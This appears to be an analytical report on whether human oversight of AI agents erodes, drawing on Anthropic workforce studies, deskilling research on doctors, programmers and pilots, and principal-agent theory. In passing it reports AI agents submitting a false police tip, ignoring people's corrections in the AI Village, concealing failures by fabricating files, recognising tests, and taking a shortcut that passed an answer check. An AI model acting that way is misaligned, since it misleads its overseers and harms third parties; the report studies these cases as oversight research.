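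This is weak evidence that skills declined, because Anthropic asked people about their skills but did not test them. Researchers elsewhere have tested skills in controlled studies. Some of the respondents were volunteers, and the survey was not anonymous. However, they might have been expected to praise their employer's product, so the worries they volunteered deserve some weight.

### More text than anyone can read

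Anthropic published a second study of its workforce in October 2026. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, the agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study, gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for the research organization and explains that the study assumes a 40-hour week for each employee and adds together the time of agents working in parallel. Six to one therefore means about 240 agent hours per employee per week, equivalent to one or two agents running day and night.

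The count leaves out agents that run entirely on their own. With those included, agents had already overtaken employees in March 2026, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* from 腾讯科技, the technology news service of the Chinese company Tencent.

An hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a person's, so these ratios say little about how much authority people have given up. A better measure for oversight is how long it would take an employee to read what the agents write. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the study's estimates for one week's output:

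| Department | Hours needed to read it | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer could not read everything even by using all 168 hours in a week. At the assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute, the engineers' total is more than six million words. An engineer who spent an entire 40-hour work week reading would get through 9% of them.

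The figure overstates the problem because nobody needs to read every word an agent produces on the way to a result, just as a manager doesn't need to hear an employee's every thought. It also understates the problem, because 250 words a minute is a speed for reading ordinary prose, and checking code for mistakes is usually slower.

Azevedo's arithmetic for review shows how little random reading could achieve at this volume. Suppose the agents' work is right 90% of the time, and an engineer spends ten hours a week reading a random sample of it and catches 70% of the errors she comes across. She will read 2.4% of the output and raise its accuracy from 90% to less than 90.2%. Almost all the benefit of review must therefore come from choosing well what to read or from automatic tests.

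The study's reading estimates are the strongest evidence in the case for the fourth mechanism, in which there is more output than people can review. They show that engineers cannot be reading most of the output. They don't show whether engineers are careless in approving what they haven't read.

### Waiting for a human

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent about 80% of the time in employees' sessions waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. One engineer complained that the agents present trivial requests as urgently as serious ones, like a child who wants a juice box opened while another is bleeding from a cut finger.

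Hochstein, who writes about software failures, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. This also matters for oversight, because if managers treat an agent's waiting time as waste, the obvious way to reduce it is to let the agent proceed without asking. But an idle agent may cost very little, and the person it is waiting for may be reading something important.

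A principal that sees checking mainly as a delay has a reason not to check, which is part of the seventh mechanism. The evidence of this at Anthropic is slight. One employee described an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything, but people can feel pressure to work fast without deciding to check less.

Employees have responded by doing more meta-work, which means managing agents. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of their sessions, and it was 29% among infrastructure staff. Examples include building dashboards, reviewing agents' performance, and setting up one agent to sort the requests of others. The figures come from an automatic classifier that examined a sample of one-line chat summaries. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays an article in the Guardian, describes the 22% as a share of employees' time, but the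 classifier counted chats.

The rise in meta-work is evidence that these employees were not simply neglecting oversight. They noticed that they could not keep up and built tools to help, whereas most legislators did less about the agencies they oversaw. But meta-work also includes planning and writing instructions for agents, so only part of it is oversight. When one agent reviews another's output and a person reads only the review, the person has no independent account to compare it with.

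The median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, and technical staff without managerial duties spend 16% more. Some of the increase is due to the company's growth. Employees also repeatedly told the researchers that working together face to face was essential, according to IT之家's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site. Meetings may help people notice the agents' mistakes, but nobody has measured whether they do.

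### Fewer junior engineers

Anthropic's technical hiring has also shifted away from junior employees. From early 2025 to mid-2026, their share of new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Both shares hardly changed outside the technical departments.

Managers first discussed needing fewer junior engineers in January 2026, in the teams that used Claude most. In April, the engineering and research departments made junior hiring a lower priority. Park reports that in a survey that month, about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth in software engineering said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Most managers in both groups did not say this, but the timing and the contrast with other departments make AI a likely cause of much of the change.

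This differs from the staff cuts in Congress. Anthropic tripled in size within a year, and its technical staff grew too. If the technical staff at least doubled, the number of juniors rose by at least a third, even though their share fell. Nothing suggests that the company is short of experienced people now.

Hochstein observes that if the whole industry stops hiring juniors, it will eventually run out of senior engineers. A single firm can avoid the problem by recruiting people trained elsewhere, so each firm saves money immediately by leaving the training to others. The shortage would take years to appear. The industry would then have lost expertise through turnover, the third mechanism, without any firm having dismissed an expert. For now this is a forecast, although surveys at other firms provide some evidence of how widespread the change is.

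The hiring criteria may matter as much as the numbers. Managers now emphasize judgement and the ability to work independently more than they used to, and technical expertise in a particular field less. That makes sense if agents can supply the technical knowledge. But the security engineer who recognized a dangerous solution needed judgement about security in particular, and people may not be able to develop that judgement without first doing the work.

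Existing staff are also moving around more. Among people who had been at Anthropic for at least a year, the monthly rate of moves between departments was 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes a team that used to write short texts for the company's website, such as the greetings on Claude's home page. In the spring of 2026 the team began using AI for these texts, and its members moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. They now evaluate the model that does their old work, and they are well qualified to do so because they once did that work themselves, but their successors may not be.

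### The quality of the code

If oversight were failing badly, one might expect the code to get worse. Wilmers and colleagues tested this by comparing code written by a person's agents with code that person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. They measured how much code people deleted within 90 days, how much bug fixes removed and how often people reversed changes, among other signs of trouble. Park reports that people deleted or reversed both kinds of code equally often.

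This is the best evidence against decline. Comparing each person with themselves removes the most obvious bias, that better engineers might use agents more or less than others. The result also agrees with Anthropic's wider impression. According to IT之家, the company concedes that more code is not necessarily better, but says it has seen no sign that quality is falling.

Several things could nevertheless hide a problem. People choose which tasks to give an agent, and in the 2025 survey they tended to choose ones that were easy to check. They may also correct the agent's mistakes before committing code to the shared codebase, so the comparison may reflect the quality of their review as much as that of the agents. And somebody has to notice a fault before deleting or reversing the code that contains it. If engineers had become worse at noticing faults in both kinds of code, both rates would fall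 and the comparison would still show no difference.

At the same fault rate, more code also means more faults. Engineers made about five times as many commits each in 2026 as in December 2025. If, hypothetically, 2% of commits had to be reversed, an engineer who used to make 100 commits would have gone from two reversals to about ten. Each reversal takes somebody's attention, which Anthropic is short of.

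The study also found that engineers produced more code after they adopted agents. It compared 192 engineers who had started using agents with 74 who had not, following each person over time. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that engineers did not adopt agents at random. For example, an engineer may start using an agent just when a big project begins, and would have written more code anyway.

### Two months to notice a false tip

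Some problems at Anthropic have gone unnoticed for a long time. In October 2026 the company disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In July, one model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times covered the case. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

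The tip did little harm because the police system marked it as spam. That may also be why no fire alarm went off, since the police had no reason to find out where a spam message came from. Anthropic had to find the problem in its own records. The delay is good evidence that its routine checks missed or were slow to find at least one action that affected the outside world, but a single case cannot show whether those checks used to be better.

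Anthropic took authority back easily once it knew. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations and needed nobody else's consent. The sixth mechanism, in which authority is harder to take back than to grant, was therefore absent here. The company would probably find it much harder to stop using Claude to write code, since its staff would have to take over most of the programming.

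### Checking Anthropic's account

According to Bot Mutiny, researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned the motives and framing of the October study. The study came out shortly before an expected stock market listing and describes hypothetical start-ups in which a single founder directs swarms of agents and earns billions in revenue. Axios had made a similar point about an earlier Anthropic study, noting that the company gains users and investors if its technology looks revolutionary.

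The criticism applies to some numbers more than others. Figures such as six agent hours for each human hour, or 424 hours of reading a week, would alarm anyone concerned with oversight, but publishing them also advertises how much the product can do. Anthropic had less reason to publish its engineers' fears about their skills or a complaint from the police. The finding about code quality helps the company most, and outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic released totals and charts without the underlying data.

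Anthropic has proposed a more regular form of reporting. In September 2026 it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes three things for AI companies to measure and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own results. The first is how much of the research that produces the next AI is done by AI. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), reports that Claude leads 26% of this research. The second is how well people oversee the agents working on the company's systems and whether those people can intervene. The third is how the company divides its computing power.

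Measuring oversight separately from output is an advance, because a company can otherwise see its productivity rise without knowing what is happening to its oversight. Repeated measurements could also reveal a gradual decline that each year's managers would miss. But a company that measures its own oversight has the same conflict of interest as Boeing's designees. Anthropic plans to address this by bringing in evaluators from several outside organizations and giving them about the same access as its internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the measurements.

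An outside assessment that November showed how difficult this can be. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company had the right to remove non-public information from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

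That is a legitimate reason, and METR's access still makes its conclusions more credible than Anthropic's word alone. METR had also kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and to say whether its findings depended on that information. But according to METR, much of the missing evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so another evaluator might have read it differently. Outsiders who rely on the published version can't judge whether METR's interpretation was right.

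## Skill loss among doctors, programmers and pilots

Some of Anthropic's engineers feared they were losing the skills they needed to supervise Claude. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the same problem in industrial plants and cockpits. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Both tasks need skills that the operator no longer practises.

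An experienced operator can change the state of a plant smoothly with a few adjustments. After a long period of only watching, the same person may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth, as a novice would. Operators also usually take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal. People who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes early for their shifts to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

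Monitoring is also hard. Even motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a screen where almost nothing happens. And if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge also noted that the first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand, so the new systems might be "riding on their skills", which later operators would probably lack. Deskilling covers both experts losing a skill and beginners failing to acquire one, but the two need different tests. Researchers have to test experts before and after they start using automation, and compare beginners who learn with automation to those who learn without it.

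### Doctors after three months with AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. It then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

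The main objection is that the two periods differed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The patients were slightly younger, and the doctors may have been more hurried. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' sex and for whether they were at least 60, but had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers that an important gap and thinks some confounding probably remains.

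Five of the nineteen doctors, all women, also account for about two thirds of the missing detections. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The fourteen men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be chance. Rates fell most at the clinics where they had started highest, as one would expect if those high rates were partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination did not change.

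Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may look good in trials partly because doctors who are used to it do worse without it. But the figure could also be low because the second group of patients had fewer adenomas.

Lack of practice is an unlikely cause, because these doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI and had decades of experience. Budzyń and colleagues think people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off, which would be a loss of attention more than of skill.

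*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
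|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly before and after AI. For the experienced doctors, the result is precise enough to make a drop as large as the Polish one unlikely, although the two studies counted different things. However, AI never improved their detection, so they may have paid little attention to it, in which case they were unlikely to become dependent on it.

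Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation for the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may fade after doctors stop using AI. The ability would then be easy to recover, but doctors would still be weakest while using AI, when they need to notice what it misses.

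The evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline, though over that long a period they may have improved for other reasons.

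### Programmers learning a new library

There is better evidence that people fail to learn a skill when AI does the work for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half could use an AI chat assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

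The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. Programmers without AI had to work out what had gone wrong, and some of the errors were hard to fix without understanding how Trio works.

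Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had used it:

| Use of AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI find and fix errors, again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
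| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, while the twelve in the last three averaged about 69%, slightly more than the programmers who had no AI. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able. The groups are also small, and the highest-scoring one had only two people.

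The experiment lasted about an hour, and no participant needed Trio for their job. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a far weaker model than those behind today's coding agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more because agents require even less of the user. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

### Other experiments on learning

Some later experiments support Shen and Tamkin's result. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had worked without AI did better on both an immediate and a later quiz. Right after the session, 85% of them could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those who had used AI. The students without AI had also spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, which may explain part of the difference. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar pattern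 with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. The first group's results with AI overstated what they could do alone, much as corrected output makes an agent look more accurate than it is.

Some experiments found contrary results. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI while studying did better on a later test without it. Their advantage was about a quarter of what the other students had learned in the session, and some of it remained after a week. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had trained with a code generator wrote code about as well the next day as those who had trained without one.

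How people use AI may explain much of this disagreement. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that the students who gained from AI were mainly those who had asked it to explain concepts. Students who had it write text for them lost their gains when they could no longer use it. The review also describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved people's immediate results but worsened their later results without it, mainly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In these comparisons, too, people had chosen how to use the AI.

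A beginner who never learns to debug has no skill to refresh. Some companies, including Anthropic, are also now hiring relatively fewer juniors to train.

### What pilots forgot

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours.

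The 16 pilots could still fly by hand. With the autopilot and the display that tells a pilot how to steer turned off, they mostly kept to their assigned course, height and speed, although only two said they practised this at least sometimes.

The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognizing that an instrument had failed. All 16 had learned to navigate without a flight computer, but none still practised it. When they had to do it in the simulator, they missed five of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of almost 4,700 feet.

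This agrees with a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, in which pilots stopped flying for four months. They kept most of their hand-eye skills but got significantly worse at remembering procedures and recognizing abnormal situations.

Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% of the time when they flew with the least automation. Their performance on the mental tasks was related to how often their minds wandered under automation. Casner and colleagues conclude that pilots may keep these skills if they keep actively supervising the automation.

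No one had tested these 16 pilots before they began to rely on automation, so the experiment cannot show how much skill they had lost. The 1971 study did test pilots before and after a break, but they had stopped flying altogether.

### Doing the work and judging it

An overseer needs to notice when somebody else's work is wrong, which is a different skill from doing the work. A pilot can hold a steady altitude and still not realize that the altimeter is faulty. Casner and colleagues found that pilots had the most trouble with the skills they needed to check the automation, which makes the result worse for oversight than it first appears.

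Shen and Tamkin designed their quiz with this distinction in mind. They left out questions that required people to write code, since remembering exact syntax matters less when AI can supply it. They tested whether people could read code, find errors and understand the ideas behind the library, so their result is direct evidence about some of the skills a reviewer needs.

In colonoscopy, the skill of finding growths is harder to separate from the skill of checking the AI's work. A doctor who misses a growth when working alone would probably also miss it when the AI fails to mark it. But checking the AI also means dismissing its false alarms, and neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study measured how well doctors did that.

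People can judge some work they can't do themselves. Members of Congress can see that patients are dying on a waiting list without knowing how to run a hospital, and a programmer can test whether a program gives the right answer without knowing how to write it. This works best when mistakes have visible results, and less well for a security flaw, which may do no damage until somebody exploits it.

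None of these studies measured whether people who supervise an AI system for months or years catch fewer of its mistakes than they did at the start, which is the comparison that matters most for oversight.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), argues that agents produce more than people can follow and keep asking for approval, so people take shortcuts. For example, experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Mitchell and colleagues argue that, over time, people lose the knowledge and critical thinking they would need to oversee agents better.

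They add that developers may then make the problem worse. If a company trains its agents on approvals from tired users, the agents may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

The first part of the argument is well supported. Anthropic's engineers, for instance, would need more than ten working weeks to read what their agents write in one. The evidence for lasting damage is weaker. Much of it concerns people who use AI for their own work rather than supervise agents, including a study that recorded lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on developers' own accounts of struggling to pay attention, which are much better evidence of boredom than of lost skill. They describe the training problem only as a possibility.

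Mitchell and colleagues' claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" also goes further than the other research supports. The pilots whose attention stayed on the flight seem to have kept more of their skills, and the two programmers who questioned the AI about its code scored highest. This suggests that careful supervision may help people stay competent, and that the danger is passive supervision. The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose make sense only if something like this is true.

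They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply, correctly, that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent acts, and its user has to keep track of a long plan as it unfolds. They also say that agents are improving too fast for people to adapt, but this is a prediction, and the Norwegian doctors' results are a reason not to assume that skills will always decline.

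### Practice, simulators and thinking first

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. The pilot studies support regular practice but also show that people may practise the wrong thing. Eleven of the 16 pilots in Casner and colleagues' study at least sometimes flew by hand with the steering display on, though hand-flying was the skill that lasted best. None practised navigating without the computer. For someone who reviews an agent's code, the equivalent of navigation is probably finding faults without AI, and writing a little code by hand every week might not maintain that skill.

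Practising without AI may not be enough to preserve skill. The Polish clinics already alternated between days with and without AI, one of the measures Mitchell and colleagues recommend. If AI did cause the fall in detection there, doing almost half the examinations unaided did not prevent it.

People may also skip the practice. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second about 25% did, despite clear warnings. Supervised tests could give people a reason to practise properly. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Users whose practice looked more AI-assisted generally improved more slowly, except for those who also appeared on rosters for major contests that ban AI. This is probably because these contests select people who have really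 learned the skill, so the result does not prove that a test would make everyone else learn it.

Simulators let people practise handling rare faults. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but operators needed a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so she recommended teaching general ways of solving problems instead of fixed responses. She also pointed out that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

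Software can also make people think before it shows them an answer. A reviewer might have to record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or say what evidence would change their mind. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and colleagues that found such steps reduced overreliance on AI. This is evidence that the steps improve decisions at the time, but it doesn't show that they preserve skills for years. The same research suggests that people may like these systems less. Some AI products already have a learning mode meant to help users understand the work, but a user in a hurry can leave it off.

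## Which mechanisms carry over to AI agents

Nobody has studied people who supervise AI agents for long enough to find out whether they get worse at it. The record for legislatures and regulators is much longer, and *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) argues that it is relevant to AI. Administrative law has had to deal with agencies that know more about their fields than the legislatures that create them, and that may drift from their original goals. But firms differ from legislatures, and AI agents differ from officials, in ways that make some mechanisms less likely and others worse.

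### Firms and legislatures

A firm has one chain of command, so a manager who stops trusting an agent can withdraw its access without assembling a majority or waiting for a president's signature. The FAA similarly took back from Boeing, on its own authority, the job of issuing certificates.

Firms may learn of problems more slowly than Congress does, though. Congress has an opposing party, the press, the courts and GAO to alert it, and agencies must publish their rules. A firm's agents mostly work out of public view, and people they harm may not know that an agent was responsible. The Philadelphia police, for example, received the false tip from Anthropic's model as ordinary spam.

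### Officials and AI agents

Principal-agent theory assumes that agents have interests of their own, which the principal tries to align with its own through rewards and penalties. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, accept the theory's description of delegation but argue that this assumption does not fit AI agents. An AI agent can still do things its principal doesn't want, because of dispositions acquired in training or because its behaviour drifts. Tomašev and colleagues also say that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but expect this to change once agents act for many people and organizations.

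Some of the conditions that help the legislature in Lupia and McCubbins's model learn from an alarm are therefore weaker with AI agents. A penalty for lying may not deter an agent that has no salary or career to lose. Effort is also less informative, because an AI agent can produce a long and careful-looking proposal in minutes.

Verification, however, becomes much easier. Unlike a legislature overseeing a civil servant, a firm can log an agent's actions, give it the same task a hundred times, and run copies with slightly different information to see what changes the result. The firm can also often undo an agent's work by restoring an earlier version of a file.

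Having one AI system check another would be a further advantage if their mistakes were independent, but often they are not. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, cites a comparison of over 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had three possible wrong answers, random errors would match about a third of the time. A firm that investigates only when two models' answers differ would miss about 60% of the cases where both are wrong. Copies of a single model probably make the same mistakes even more often.

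Agents can also pass errors to one another. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts during a public experiment called the AI Village. A Claude model then created an empty file named after the list, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The mistake spread even though the group included models from different companies.

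Human subordinates also absorb the norms of their profession, and a manager can find out in conversation whether they have understood the point of a task. Baum and colleagues note that neither works reliably with an AI agent. An update can change the behaviour of every copy of an agent on the same day, so what a reviewer has learned about the old version's typical mistakes may no longer apply.

### The seven mechanisms compared

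| Mechanism | Earlier cases | Organizations using AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Checking falls as trust grows | Claude Code's experienced users approve more actions automatically; Congress and the FAA had other reasons for checking less | Supported by data, but may reverse |
| 2. Cuts to staff and budgets | Congress and California cut expert staff for political reasons | Plausible but untested |
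| 3. Loss of skill | Michigan's term-limited legislators became more confused about monitoring; beginners who let AI write their code learned less | Supported by data for beginners, untested for long-time supervisors |
| 4. Volume outruns review | British MPs face over 1,000 instruments a year; Anthropic's engineers cannot read most of what their agents write | Supported by data |
| 5. Dependence on the agent's information | The FAA relied on Boeing's account of MCAS | Plausible, with evidence from single cases |
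| 6. Recall is harder than the grant | Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to end an emergency if the president objects; the FAA needed nobody's consent | Unlikely for legal reasons, plausible for practical ones |
| 7. The principal gains by not looking | Congress stopped reviewing emergencies while it could still end them by simple majority | Plausible but untested |

### Trust and a possible reversal

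If trust alone makes firms check less, they should check more when they lose that trust. A survey by the technology news site VentureBeat, reported in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026), may show this happening. In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organizations use autonomous agents said their organizations let agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or were building towards this within a year. In August, 56% said so. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

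A change this large in one month calls for some caution because VentureBeat surveyed separate, self-selected groups of readers and panel members rather than the same firms twice. Only about 118 of the 140 August respondents worked for organizations with autonomous agents, so even a random sample of that size would have had a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The August group also included more people with the final say on buying AI, but this does not explain the fall, because the share among those buyers also fell, from 88% to 61%.

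The August figure combines the 32% whose organizations already allowed unreviewed changes with the 24% whose organizations were only building towards them. Some of the fall may therefore reflect firms abandoning plans rather than taking back authority.

The survey does not establish what caused the reversal, though respondents had reasons to be careful. Among those whose organizations test AI before deploying it, 61% said that an agent or another AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year. If the reversal is real, firms can become cautious again much faster than Congress regained its staff, but a firm that keeps human approval still needs people who can judge what they are approving.

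### Staff and skills

Firms have a more direct motive to cut experts than Congress or California had. They often use agents to save on labour, and the people who used to do a job are usually best able to check it. So far there is little sign that firms are cutting reviewers. Anthropic's technical staff grew even as it hired relatively fewer juniors. In VentureBeat's August survey, 30% of respondents named human review as the reliability investment that would grow most, about as many as in July. That was the most common answer, though its lead over monitoring tools could be due to chance.

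The evidence on skill carries over best for people who never acquire it, such as Michigan's term-limited legislators and beginners who let AI write their code. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a "central dilemma" in which using AI may undermine the expertise people need to oversee it. It mentions lack of feedback as well as lack of practice, since reviewers cannot improve if they never learn how their decisions turned out. Its evidence for the loss of expertise comes partly from the Polish colonoscopy study, so it adds little to the case that people who were already experts lose their skill.

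### More than anyone can follow

The volume of material to review is probably a worse problem with AI agents than in any legislature. Three advisers can help a Lords committee sift 1,000 instruments a year partly because officials write instruments for people to read. But much of what agents write is meant for other software or for their own use.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, Data & Society, July 2026) describes a system of five agents answering a trivia question. The agents had to name the two US cities where presidents were born that are farthest apart from west to east. They exchanged 90 messages and produced a log of 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 250 words a minute.

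Passi and Singh argue that putting a person in the loop achieves little unless that person knows what the agent can and cannot do, sees enough of its work, can direct it, and can step in before a failure spreads. In the systems they studied, builders had concentrated on letting users step in, and sometimes on letting them direct the agent, but had done less to help them understand its abilities and see its work. A confirmation button is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done, but without that account users cannot tell when to press the button.

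They also argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because users become complacent and failures are harder to notice. That may be true, but in Aghion and Tirole's model the principal is still better off with the more reliable agent.

Reviewing everything would often defeat the purpose of delegating. Baum and colleagues imagine the head of a research group whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. The agent saves her little time if she approves every reply, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she might discover too late that it has, for example, told a journalist about unpublished work.

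### A right answer by the wrong method

The FAA did not understand MCAS partly because Boeing withheld documents. A firm can keep a full record of what its own agents do, but it may still rely on the agents' account because the record is too long or too hard to interpret. Passi and Singh observed this difficulty in a computational biology laboratory that was testing whether agents could do ordinary research tasks.

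In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged those figures across the group. Instead it used one fly to represent all of them. By luck, that fly's speed was close to the true average, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The agent would have passed if the researchers had checked only its answer, but they also reviewed its steps and found the mistake.

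Another task was to label the moments when a fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher warned that an agent could shift every label by one video frame if it moved data between two programming languages, because indexing starts at zero in one language and at one in the other. The program would run without errors, and the graph would still look plausible.

These researchers knew the right method, and finding mistakes was the purpose of their work. Someone with a deadline has more reason to accept a plausible answer. An agent's explanation of its own work may be incomplete or wrong, so asking for one is not a safe shortcut. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files. Newer models also recognize tests more often, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

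### Control through routine approval

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that control can pass to whoever filters the information and drafts the decisions, even if somebody else must still approve them. This is close to Aghion and Tirole's idea of real authority, but Niu's examples come from imperial China. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister to concentrate power in the throne. No ruler could handle all the paperwork alone, so secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could write a different reply, but he would have to work through the matter himself, while approving the draft took little effort. According to the dynasty's official history, the emperor approved whatever the secretaries proposed.

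AI agents create a similar difference in effort. To check a legal brief written by AI, a lawyer has to read the cases it cites. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 US case, a lawyer did not do this and submitted a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. But frequent approval of the secretaries' replies is ambiguous evidence, as it is with Claude Code's users, because the replies may simply have been good.

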